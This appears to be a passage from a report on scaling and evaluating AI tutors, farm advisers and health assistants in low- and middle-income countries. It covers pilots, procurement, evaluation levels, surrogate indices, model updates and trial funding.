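Over the first few months, Mindspark's gains were less than half as large as in Delhi in mathematics and about half as large in Hindi, but the programme cost less than a quarter as much, so each dollar bought roughly twice as much learning. After 18 months, the gains had grown to 0.22 SD in mathematics and 0.20 SD in Hindi. Pupils in the other schools gained 0.47 and 0.31 SD over the same period, so Mindspark increased learning by about half in mathematics and two thirds in Hindi. Unlike the AI tutors in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, it helped weaker and stronger pupils about equally.

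To save money, the funders and the government had each lab assistant cover three or four schools in the third year, and use of Mindspark immediately fell by half. Staff saw this in the usage data and worked with the schools, and use recovered by November. Over the whole year, use was about 15 percent lower than the year before. The estimated yearly gain fell from 0.14 to 0.10 SD in mathematics and from 0.12 to 0.07 SD in Hindi.

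Muralidharan and Singh attribute this decline to lower use, because pupils learned as much per hour as before. Lower use can't explain all of it, since a 15 percent drop in use would lower the gains by about 15 percent, and they fell by 29 and 42 percent. The rest may be chance, as the declines were not statistically significant. Pupils may also have lost as much ordinary teaching as before and got less practice in exchange. In either case, an assistant who knew no mathematics made more difference to the software programme than anyone else.

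Even in Rajasthan, Mindspark's developer chose large schools that had the space and wiring for a lab, so poorer schools might gain less. Other attempts to put software into ordinary lessons have gone badly. De Barros (2023) worked with an Indian state government to test a programme that encouraged teachers to blend video into their lessons, in a trial of 240 schools and more than 25,000 pupils. After 11 months, the programme had lowered mathematics scores by 0.15 SD. De Barros ruled out poor implementation as the reason, so the programme apparently did harm when teachers used it as intended. Muralidharan and Singh cite a Brazilian trial of Khan Academy that found no significant effect, and a successful literacy programme whose cheaper version made results much worse.

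A separate Indian programme, which uses a similar product from a company called ConveGenius in Andhra Pradesh's government schools, has done better. In a trial of 14,000 pupils led by Kremer between 2023 and 2025, those with the software learned about 2.3 times as much as those without, according to the magazine EducationWorld. More than 1,200 schools now use it. *Scaling the personalized adaptive learning program in Andhra Pradesh, India* (Cupito et al., 2025) registers a new evaluation of the programme as run by the government. Kenya's contract-teacher programme failed under government management.

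### When a pilot ends although it worked

A study of American cities suggests that trial results have little influence on which changes governments adopt. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) tracked what cities did after testing nudges. Collins reports in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that the cities adopted 30 percent of the nudges that had a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25 percent of those that had seemed to do harm. Cities were far more likely to keep a change if they had tested it on a letter they already sent than if they had created a new letter for the trial. After a trial, nobody has the job of writing, paying for and sending a new letter.

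A digital health service needs much more of this than a letter does. An AI assistant could face all of the usual obstacles, which are listed below.

Karamagi and colleagues warn that digital health tools close when the project ends unless governments adopt them. Even a successful funder such as DIV can disappear. The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)* explains that DIV stopped taking applications in 2017 because its budget was uncertain. Congress later gave it a guaranteed sum each year, but the US government closed USAID in 2025. The team now runs an independent organisation, the DIV Fund. A pilot waiting for a second DIV grant would have had to find a new donor, whatever its results.

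**Ministries are often not ready to run the service or pay for it.** Donors paid most of the $4.5 million cost of setting up mTrac in Uganda. The health ministry then took over the internet connections and software maintenance, but not the cost of the text messages, according to *Beyond pilotitis* (Huang, Blaschke and Lucas, 2017). The ministry also had too few skilled staff to run a system of that size, and had to create a new division for it. mTrac was one of the best-supported digital services in Africa, but four years after its national launch began, it still relied on outside money for every message.

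**Procurement rules favour equipment.** Muralidharan and Singh say that Indian governments spend far more on computers than on learning software, even though computers alone usually have no effect on learning. A politician can show voters a new computer lab, and officials can easily compare bids for identical laptops. Learning programmes differ in many ways, so the official who picks one has to defend the choice. Commercial software may also lack a buyer once a pilot ends. Tim Manchester, commenting on McCann's article, described Tanzanian health projects that "hit the wall" after the test phase because nobody would or could buy the software. Donors there did not pay for proprietary products.

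**Record systems do not connect.** After the SARS epidemic, China built a national system for reporting infectious diseases within 24 hours, but it did not connect to hospitals' existing record systems, so doctors had to enter the same details twice. A national office may tolerate this because it gets the data, but doctors have a reason to stop the second entry as soon as nobody is checking. AI Consult avoided the problem in Kenya because it ran inside Penda's electronic records. In a public clinic that keeps paper registers, a clinician would have to type up each visit to get the advice.

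**Staff have too much to do.** Manchester mentioned health centres that were running two mobile phone trials at once for different programmes. Officials in one Chinese province eventually paid workers for each malaria case they reported, to make up for the extra work, and data quality rose considerably.

A service can also fail because the rest of the health system can't respond to the problems it finds. mTrac at first included village health volunteers, who reported each week how much malaria medicine and antibiotic they had left. The reports showed more and more villages running out. The reporting worked, but Uganda's supply chain could not deliver the missing medicine, and the programme suspended the volunteers' part of the system. An AI assistant that told thousands of patients to get a test would have the same problem if the clinics had no test kits.

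The buyer may also judge a programme by a different measure than the researchers do. In Rajasthan, Mindspark raised scores on the researchers' tests but not on the official school exams. The average eighth-grader was working at a fourth-grade level in mathematics, so more than 97 percent of the mathematics questions Mindspark gave eighth-graders were below their grade, while the exams tested the eighth-grade syllabus. An education minister who looked only at exam results would conclude that the programme had failed.

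When governments will not scale up a pilot, companies may not either. Kremer suggests that they often see too little profit in it, for example when the government is the only large customer and can hold the price down, or when competitors can easily copy the product. This is a hypothesis, but it fits software for community health workers, which he lists as an innovation of high social value that investors would pass over.

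### What AI changes

AI greatly reduces one cost, that of answering questions. In the Rwandan laboratory test, each answer cost about a third of a US cent. At that price, the model would cost about $170,000 a year if a million farmers each asked one question a week. Paying agronomists to answer the same 52 million questions would cost far more.

Software is a small part of the cost of these programmes. Mindspark's programme in Rajasthan cost $37 per pupil in its second year, including an allowance of $2 for the software licence, so free AI software would save only about 5 percent. Most of the rest went on computers, repairs, lab assistants and training, which cheaper AI models would not make less expensive. Assistants that people use on their own phones avoid many of these costs, which is a good reason to expect farm and health advice on WhatsApp to spread more easily than tutoring in schools.

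A low price also doesn't guarantee that someone will pay it. Text messages were cheap too, but the Ugandan ministry still left donors to pay for them.

A scripted chatbot needs every message translated and checked for each new language, whereas a language model can answer in many languages from the start, with only a small loss of quality in the Rwandan test. This removes one reason why pilots stay in the region where they began. Local content is still necessary, since advice about a medicine is useless if no shop stocks it.

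The supplier is a bigger worry, because most of the assistants in the trials ran on models from American companies, which can raise prices, change a model or withdraw it. In the example of a million farmers, a replacement model that cost three times as much would add about $350,000 a year. A ministry would normally owe this in dollars, even if its own currency had fallen. A donor's ban on proprietary software, like the one in Tanzania, would rule out these models.

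This dependence is weaker than it was for proprietary software. An assistant sends text to a model and gets text back, so developers can replace one model with another much more easily than a ministry could replace a records system. Some model developers also release models that others can run on their own computers, but this takes servers and engineers, and Uganda's ministry was short of staff even for a database. Someone also has to check that the new model's advice is at least as good, and there may be no grant to pay for that after the pilot ends.

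AI services also produce detailed usage data automatically, which helped to rescue Mindspark's third year. Muralidharan and Singh recommend such data as a cheap way to monitor a growing programme, because pupils' gains rose in proportion to the time they spent on the exercises. Usage data can serve this purpose only after a trial has shown that more use means more benefit. In the Tennessee schools, pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo did not learn more, so the district could not have used a rising message count to judge learning.

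### Services without trials, and trials without services

Some AI services already operate at large scale without a trial of their effects. In 2023 India's agriculture ministry launched Kisan e-Mitra, a voice and text chatbot in 11 languages that answers farmers' questions, mainly about a scheme that pays landholding families 6,000 rupees a year. In 2025 the ministry reported that the chatbot had answered more than 9.5 million queries and was receiving over 20,000 a day. More than 90 million farmers receive the payments, so that is only about one query for every ten recipients in two years. There seems to be no randomized trial of the chatbot's effect on farmers.

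A digital service can reach millions of people and still get little use. Kremer describes an automated telephone line that had given farming advice to 3.1 million people and gained 600,000 new callers a year, yet use was low. Callers had to find their way through menus covering 21 crops in several languages. Many gave up, and only 52 percent reached any advice. The team tested changes to the menus on random groups of callers and raised this share to 63 percent.

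The table sets several services beside each other. The figures for reach count different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Service | Reach | Randomized evidence on the final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kisan e-Mitra, India | More than 9.5 million queries | Apparently none |
| FarmerChat, several countries | More than a million users | Trials end in 2027 and 2028 |
| Ama Krushi, India (no generative AI) | Almost 7 million farmers | Modest rise in rice yields |
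| Mindspark, India (no language model) | 266,000 pupils | About 0.2 SD after 18 months |
| AI Consult, Kenya | 16 clinics | No significant difference in treatment failure |
| Copilot tutoring, Nigeria | 657 pupils | 0.24 SD in English |
| Business mentor, Kenya | 322 owners | No average effect, weaker owners lost |

Only two services have both a large reach and a measured benefit. Both are older Indian services that did not rely on generative AI when researchers tested them. The Kenyan business mentor and the assistant in Kano were research projects, and neither seems to have led to a lasting service, which was probably right given their results.

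Operators of large services could test them without much trouble. For Kisan e-Mitra, the most important outcome is whether eligible farmers get their money, and the government already has the payment records. It could tell a random half of a few hundred villages about the chatbot and compare payments between the two groups a few months later.

### Services that did grow

Some digital services in poorer countries have scaled. mTrac began as a pilot in two Ugandan districts in 2009 and 2010, and by March 2013 it covered every government health facility in all 112 districts. By mid-2015 about 4,400 facilities were using it. DHIS2 started in South Africa in 1996 and had spread to 47 countries by 2017. Two of the five DIV innovations that Kremer's team could value were digital: a system for monitoring attendance and software for community health workers. *E-Learning for Medical Education in Sub-Saharan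 Africa and Low-Resource Settings* cites a World Health Organization survey which found that pilots were becoming fewer and large projects more common, though coordination between them remained poor.

Kremer and Thomas, in *Which Development Innovations Scale*, looked for what the successes in DIV's portfolio had in common. An innovation was more likely to reach a million people if it used an existing way of reaching them, cost little per person and built on rigorous evaluations. The evidence is thin because DIV had few successes to compare. The link between rigorous evaluation and scale may also partly reflect the ability of the teams, since capable teams both run good evaluations and expand well. But similar traits turn up in the cases outside the portfolio.

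mTrac is the best example. Health workers sent reports from their own phones, so the programme didn't have to buy, charge or replace thousands of devices. The messages followed the paper form that the ministry already required, and the data went into the ministry's own database. Its developers put off improving the forms until the system was established, which must have been frustrating but won the ministry's support. The moratorium also kept away competitors. Huang and colleagues report that the share of facilities without malaria medicine fell from 25 to 14 percent in the 18 months after its introduction. There was no comparison group, and one of the article's authors worked for UNICEF, which helped to build mTrac, so this is weak evidence that the system improved care. It is good evidence that a system can last.

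With enough money and political will, a government can sometimes expand a digital system without a gradual approach. China spent some $100 million on its disease-reporting system after SARS frightened the government, and the system covered 68,000 health facilities by the end of 2010. Few of the countries where AI assistants are being tested could spend that much on one service.

Mindspark grew by changing the conditions in which its software was used, while leaving the software alone. More generally, Muralidharan and Singh recommend that researchers first show that an idea can work, then redesign it for the staff and budgets of an ordinary school and test it again before a government expands it. By 2024–25 Mindspark was running in 2,217 government schools in 13 Indian states. One of its funders, the Global Innovation Fund, had required the developer to publish its procedures, and competing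 companies have since used them. This also helps procurement, because officials can buy software more easily when several companies can bid with tested products. Central Square Foundation (2026) draws similar lessons from Andhra Pradesh, stressing government ownership, clear responsibilities and support for teachers.

The AI tutors in Ghana and Nigeria have so far completed only the first of these steps. The one in Sierra Leone has perhaps completed half of the second, because ordinary teachers used Gemini in place of ordinary lessons. Farm and health assistants may have a shorter route to scale, because they could join services that already have a budget and millions of users. On Ama Krushi's hotline, for example, a language model could take the routine calls, and its developers could compare it with the agronomists before giving it more of them.

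## How to evaluate AI assistants in use

An organisation that adds a language model to an existing service has to decide what to test first and which later changes are large enough to need a new test. Engineers tend to test a model by scoring its answers, which can take days, while economists tend to run trials, which can take years. In April 2025 Abrol, Chia and colleagues proposed in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* that organisations do both, with two steps in between. The Center for Global Development's *The London Convening* describes how 30 experts from computer science, economics and other fields debated the proposal that December. The revised version, the Generative AI Evaluation Playbook, came out in April 2026.

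### Four levels of evaluation

Many non-profits and governments cannot afford the most advanced methods, so the playbook sets a minimum for each level. The table condenses the Center for Global Development's summary.

| Level | Question | Typical measure | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Accuracy or empathy of its answers | Two or three scoring criteria with pass marks, including one for safety; 30 to 50 test questions; expert review |
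| 2. Product | Do people use it and come back? | Share of users who return | Automatic records of use; conversations with users; a randomized test of improvements |
| 3. User | Does it change what users think, feel and do? | Knowledge, confidence, behaviour | One measure of behaviour and a short survey; an early warning of harm; a check against something outside the product |
| 4. Impact | Does it improve people's lives? | Test scores, illness, income | A comparison group, large enough to study subgroups; one frozen version or a few; cost data |

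Abrol and colleagues illustrate level 1 with an AI helpline for pregnant women. Evaluators write an ideal reply to each test message and score the AI's reply for relevance, empathy and completeness. In one message, a woman says she has a headache, has been vomiting since the previous morning and cannot see properly. The AI tells her she needs medical attention and offers to connect her to a nurse, which earns 14 points out of 15. In another, a woman complains about her mother-in-law. The AI replies that this does not appear to be a medical matter and earns 10 points, whereas the ideal reply offers sympathy and suggests counselling.

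None of the three scores measures safety directly. The playbook's minimum adds a safety measure, which for this helpline could be the share of emergencies it passes to a nurse. But a set of 50 test messages might contain only ten emergencies. Even if the helpline passed on all ten, the result would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 26 percent. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 would take about 300 emergencies without a miss. The minimum test can catch a badly written prompt, but it is too small to show that the helpline is safe.

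At level 2, the software would record how many women write once and how many write again. A low return rate is hard to interpret, because a woman who got her answer may have no reason to write again. The team could telephone some of those who stopped, and test changes, such as shorter replies, on a random half of users.

At level 3, the team would find out whether women recognize danger signs and act on them. It could ask users a few survey questions and count how many go to a clinic when the helpline advises it. It might also count the women who put off a visit after a reassuring reply, as an early warning of harm, and use the clinic's register as an outside check. The Kenyan chatbot Nena had no such check on its referrals.

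At level 4, the team would compare women who have the helpline with women who do not, ideally assigned at random. The most important outcome is the survival of mothers and babies, but deaths are too rare for most trials. If 3 percent of newborns died without the helpline and it prevented one in ten of those deaths, a trial would need about 48,000 women in each group to detect the difference reliably, before any allowance for clustering. Most organisations would have to measure something more common, such as births without a midwife.

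The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which the chief executive of Digital Green co-wrote, follows FarmerChat through the same levels. The assistant now serves around 1.6 million farmers in six countries.

- **Model:** Additional training raised average recall, the share of correct content that the model produced, from 0.26 to above 0.5 on one test of crop advice.
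- **Product:** Removing a lengthy registration process raised sign-up completion by 21 percent. Queries rose 31 percent when a phone company waived the data charges.
- **User:** About seven in ten Kenyan users surveyed reported acting on the advice. Women make up only 35 percent of users, and interviews suggest that many don't trust advice in a sector dominated by men.
- **Impact:** Randomized trials are under way.

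Digital Green did not finish one level before starting the next. FarmerChat already advises more than a million farmers, although the improved model still left out nearly half of the correct content on that test. The test may be harder than farmers' usual questions, but a funder should ask about the omissions before paying to reach another million farmers.

### Whether a trial should wait

Abrol and colleagues advise funders not to demand impact trials too early. A model that gives bad answers or an app that nobody opens will not raise incomes, and an organisation can discover either problem much more cheaply from its own records. Penda's experience in Kenya supports this advice. Clinicians initially made little use of the first version of AI Consult, so a trial then would have revealed little about what its advice could achieve.

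IDinsight, a research organisation that evaluates social programmes, proposes a slightly different order in *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI*. It also wants developers to check the model, the product and early changes in users first. Once the product is stable, IDinsight would run an impact trial to set a baseline, then judge later versions with A/B tests, which give two versions to randomly chosen groups of users. When enough has changed, it would run another impact trial. The Agency Fund, which helped to develop the original framework, also describes evaluation as a continuing cycle in *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector*, so the two positions are now quite close.

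They still differ on how much an organisation should rely on the early levels, which screen out products that cannot work but often miss harm. Usage records would not have revealed the losses of the weaker Kenyan business owners, and the Turkish pupils' higher practice marks could easily have counted as success at level 3.

Waiting for results from the early levels of evaluation before running a trial makes sense when the main risk is that nobody will use the product. If the product could harm people without their noticing, a trial should come before any large expansion, even if the earlier results look good.

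### Whether the framework neglects delivery

IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* criticizes the first three levels of evaluation for following the user and overlooking everyone else. For example, a midwife might use an AI tool perfectly to identify a high-risk pregnancy, but the mother benefits only if she can get to a hospital that has room for her. An AI tutor may also lead teachers to prepare less for topics they think the app covers.

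IDinsight recommends a process evaluation, which compares actual delivery with what the programme's designers intended. Researchers list what each person must do differently for the tool to work, including people who don't use it themselves. They then use interviews, observation and records to check whether the tool fits existing work, whether sites have the electricity, internet and time it needs, and whether staff use it as planned.

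IDinsight cites the history of oral rehydration therapy, a cheap solution of salt and sugar for people with diarrhoea. The solution worked, but clinics preferred drips, and mothers cared more about stopping the diarrhoea than replacing lost fluid. The therapy spread after programmes began training mothers and community health workers to prepare it at home.

Delivery also mattered at Penda, where clinicians needed coaching, and in Rajasthan, where Mindspark depended on its lab assistants.

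The playbook now recommends process evaluations at every level, so its contributors have accepted much of the criticism. IDinsight goes further and would allow an impact trial only after delivery is satisfactory. This would prevent researchers from blaming the AI for a missing internet connection. But a team that fixes every weakness first may measure the effect under unusually good conditions that a government may not be able to reproduce, as happened with Kenya's contract teachers. It would be better to do the process evaluation with the staff who would run the service at scale, and to continue it during the trial to help explain the result.

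### When a process measure can stand in for an outcome

A process measure can replace an outcome if the assistant affects the outcome only through that measure and trials have established how the measure affects the outcome. Vaccination nearly meets both conditions. A chatbot that reminds parents about a vaccine prevents disease mainly by getting children vaccinated, and vaccine trials have already measured how well the vaccine protects them. Researchers can therefore count vaccinations instead of cases of disease.

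Better clinical notes are not enough to show that an AI assistant helps patients. In the Kenyan trial, notes improved without any clear gain for patients.

Often no single measure captures the whole effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to combine several. Researchers need a trial that recorded short-term results, and a separate set of older data that contains both the short-term results and the long-term outcome. From the older data they calculate the surrogate index, the average long-term outcome Y among people with given short-term results s and background x:

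μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

They then work out the index for everyone in the trial. The estimated long-term effect τ is the difference between the groups' averages:

τ = average μ with the assistant − average μ without it.

When the relationships are straight lines, this means multiplying each short-term effect by its link to the outcome and adding up the results. In an invented example, an AI tutor raises mathematics scores by 0.2 SD and reading scores by 0.1 SD. In older school records, an extra SD in mathematics goes with a graduation rate 8 percentage points higher among pupils with the same reading score. An extra SD in reading goes with a rate 6 points higher among pupils with the same mathematics score. The predicted effect on graduation is

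0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.2 percentage points.

The method requires randomization, or something equivalent, and two assumptions. Comparability means that scores predict graduation equally well in the older records and among the pupils in the trial. Surrogacy means that, among pupils with the same scores and background, those who had the tutor are as likely to graduate as those who did not. Surrogacy would fail if the tutor made pupils less willing to work without help, and this lowered graduation but not scores. Researchers cannot test surrogacy with these two datasets alone, because neither includes both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

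The Turkish experiment illustrates how wrong the prediction can be. Suppose that in ordinary classes each extra point on practice problems goes with half a point more on the exam. The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 13.7 points, so the formula predicts an exam gain of about 7 points. The pupils scored 5.4 points lower than the control group. The practice marks were a poor guide because they partly reflected the chatbot's ability.

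More motivated pupils may use an AI tutor more and also do better in exams, so usage records can exaggerate the benefit of extra use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this problem can arise even when an intervention affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. IDinsight suggests checking whether its proxies correlate with outcomes during the impact trial. That is a useful start, but showing that a change that increases use also raises scores is more convincing.

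The surrogate index has worked well in some settings. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California, a high-income setting. They set aside the known long-term outcomes at one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three others. Employment over the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect over nine years, with standard errors 35 percent smaller. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared the method with two-month results in 200 tests at Netflix. Of the changes that the index favoured, 79 percent were also worth launching on the two-month results, and the index identified 65 percent of all those worth launching. Errors at that rate would be harder to accept in a clinic than at a streaming company.

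Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, gathered the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. The experts largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions, but named some exceptions. In one, Facebook reduced its filtering of clickbait for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. The experts also warned that simple short-term measures can fail for new products, such as most AI assistants. Short-term measures that predict long-term effects well usually come from a large collection of long experiments, which few platforms have and charities are even less likely to have.

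The experts found it hard to improve on an early measurement of the outcome itself. For an AI tutor, that would be a short test taken without the AI, which is probably a better guide to next year's learning than any count of messages. It would still miss some later effects because, as *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out, people often continue to receive a treatment after the short-term measurements end, and it can keep affecting them. A pupil who uses a tutor for three years could become dependent on it in a way that a six-week trial would not detect.

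The Center for Global Development suggests building a surrogate index from measures of use and behaviour. No trial seems to have confirmed such an index for an AI assistant in a low- or middle-income country yet. Until one does, these measures can help a team choose between versions of a product, but they are weak evidence that the product improves learning or health.

### When the model changes

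The Kenyan clinics used GPT-4o throughout their trial, and OpenAI had released newer models before the results appeared. In Sierra Leone, pupils switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro during the trial. The measured gain is an average over both models, and the trial had no group that could separate their effects.

The Center for Global Development says an impact trial should, at minimum, test a single frozen version of the model or a limited number of versions. Freezing the version makes the result easy to interpret, but the result may describe a model that nobody uses any more. It also means withholding a safer model from participants if one comes out during the trial.

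Researchers can instead test the service as a whole, including its updates. They would write down in advance who may change the model and which checks a new version must pass. A health ministry buys a service that will keep changing, so a trial that includes updates is closer to what it needs to know. Clinic staff also change during trials, and the results are still useful. However, good early results could hide the harm done by a later update.

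Short trials, like those of the AI tutors in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, leave less time for the model to change. But a farm trial needs at least a season, and a short trial would miss a slow loss of skill.

Researchers can also randomize updates, so that some users get the new version while others keep the old one. This isolates the effect of the update, but that effect is usually much smaller than the effect of having an assistant at all. Before allowing for clustering, researchers need about 250 pupils in each group to reliably detect a gain of 0.25 SD, but nearly 6,300 in each group to detect an additional gain of 0.05 SD from a new version. FarmerChat has enough users for a trial of that size, but measuring thousands of harvests would be expensive. Randomized updates therefore work best when software or existing records capture the outcome.

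A/B tests also cannot show whether the assistant is still better than the alternative. A tutor that once beat ordinary homework may add nothing now that pupils have good free chatbots on their phones, even if each new version has beaten the last. The Center for Global Development recommends keeping a hold-out group, which continues without the assistant while the versions change. People in this group will probably use other AI, which makes the comparison more realistic.

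IDinsight suggests repeating the impact trial when the users, the alternatives available to them or the product have changed a lot, for example when a mathematics tutor starts teaching science. This seems the best rule for large changes. For routine updates, a developer can rerun its set of test questions automatically, and services with many users can also randomize which users receive the update.

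Trials also stay useful longer if researchers record each step between the model's answer and the outcome, as the Kenyan researchers did with the red alerts.

### Whether trials are too slow

In *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, Hanney, of the development economics publisher VoxDev, expects many trials to test AI tools that are already out of date and to produce papers that may be irrelevant when they appear five years later. He still wants economists to run these trials, but thinks they neglect bigger questions, such as whether a poor country should borrow to build data centres or which jobs it could lose to AI. Trials of individual assistants can't answer those questions, because economy-wide changes affect the control group too.

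AI trials have been faster than feared. The Kenyan trial's results came out about 11 months after the last patient joined, and the Nigerian tutoring results came out the year after the lessons. Patients in the Kenyan trial took part for only 12 weeks, so faster analysis would have saved more time than a shorter trial. Using records that schools and clinics already keep would also save time.

A government that buys tablets or retrains thousands of health workers is committed for years, longer than the AI models will be in use, so it can wait some months for evidence. Abrol and colleagues describe how the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo piloted Letrus, an AI platform that gives pupils feedback on essays, alongside a randomized evaluation. Pupils with Letrus wrote more essays and scored higher on a national writing test. The state then expanded the platform to all its schools, and six other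 states now use it. Brazil is an upper-middle-income country, but poorer governments could also run a trial during a pilot.

A full trial is fast enough for deciding whether to spend public money on the service at all, but too slow for testing a new prompt or a monthly update, for which IDinsight's A/B tests are the better choice.

### Who should run the tests

Before a trial starts, researchers can register its outcomes, sample size and planned analysis in a public database. This makes it harder to pick the most flattering result afterwards. For an AI assistant, the entry should also include the model version, the assistant's instructions and the rules for updating it. Many published trials omit the model version.

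Developers have to run much of the early testing because they have the usage data and can fix the product, but they have more reason than outside evaluators to be optimistic about its effect on people's lives. Abrol and colleagues originally called level 4 an "independent" impact evaluation. The 2026 summary drops "independent" from the title and recommends that researchers "ideally" work with external evaluators. The playbook's working group and contributors included senior staff from Penda and Digital Green, whose products are being tested in trials. These staff know the practical difficulties well, but governments may want a stricter rule on independent evaluation when they buy an assistant.

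The two Penda studies help test whether independence matters, because OpenAI was involved in the first and outside researchers led the second. Their findings were similar, but the first study's headline result was fewer errors in the records, while the second study's main outcome was patients' health. Independent researchers may therefore matter most in choosing the main outcome.

When a developer is involved in a trial, a workable compromise is for outside organisations to handle the tests and data collection, as they did in Google's trial in Sierra Leone.

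### The EVAH fund

Independent trials also need independent funding. Wellcome's *EVAH* describes a new source in health, the Evidence for AI in Health initiative. The Wellcome Trust, Gates Foundation and Novo Nordisk Foundation have committed $60 million over three years to evaluate AI health tools in low- and middle-income countries. J-PAL and the African Population and Health Research Center help run the initiative, and its findings will be free to read online.

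The first call, which closed on 1 April 2026, covered tools that help front-line health workers in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia with decisions such as diagnosis and referral. EVAH's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers up to $1 million for 3- to 12-month studies of how a recently introduced tool works in practice, and up to $3 million for 12- to 24-month impact evaluations. Both types of grant require evidence that the tool is already accurate, so the fund follows the playbook's order fairly closely. At least 80 percent of each grant must go to organisations based in the three regions.

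The larger grants would be tight for a trial of rare outcomes. Mateen of PATH thought such a trial in the Kenyan clinics would need 139,000 people. A $3 million grant would provide about $22 per person for the whole study, which might be enough if researchers could use existing medical records instead of telephoning everyone.

The funders expected to start notifying applicants in June 2026, and each would then carry out its own checks. They do not seem to have announced any awards by early December.

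The first call excluded tools that patients use directly and chatbots that are not part of health workers' routines. Decision support is a sensible place to start because a trained person reviews the advice. But nobody reviews the health advice people get from ChatGPT at home, and trials of that kind of use will need another call or another funder.
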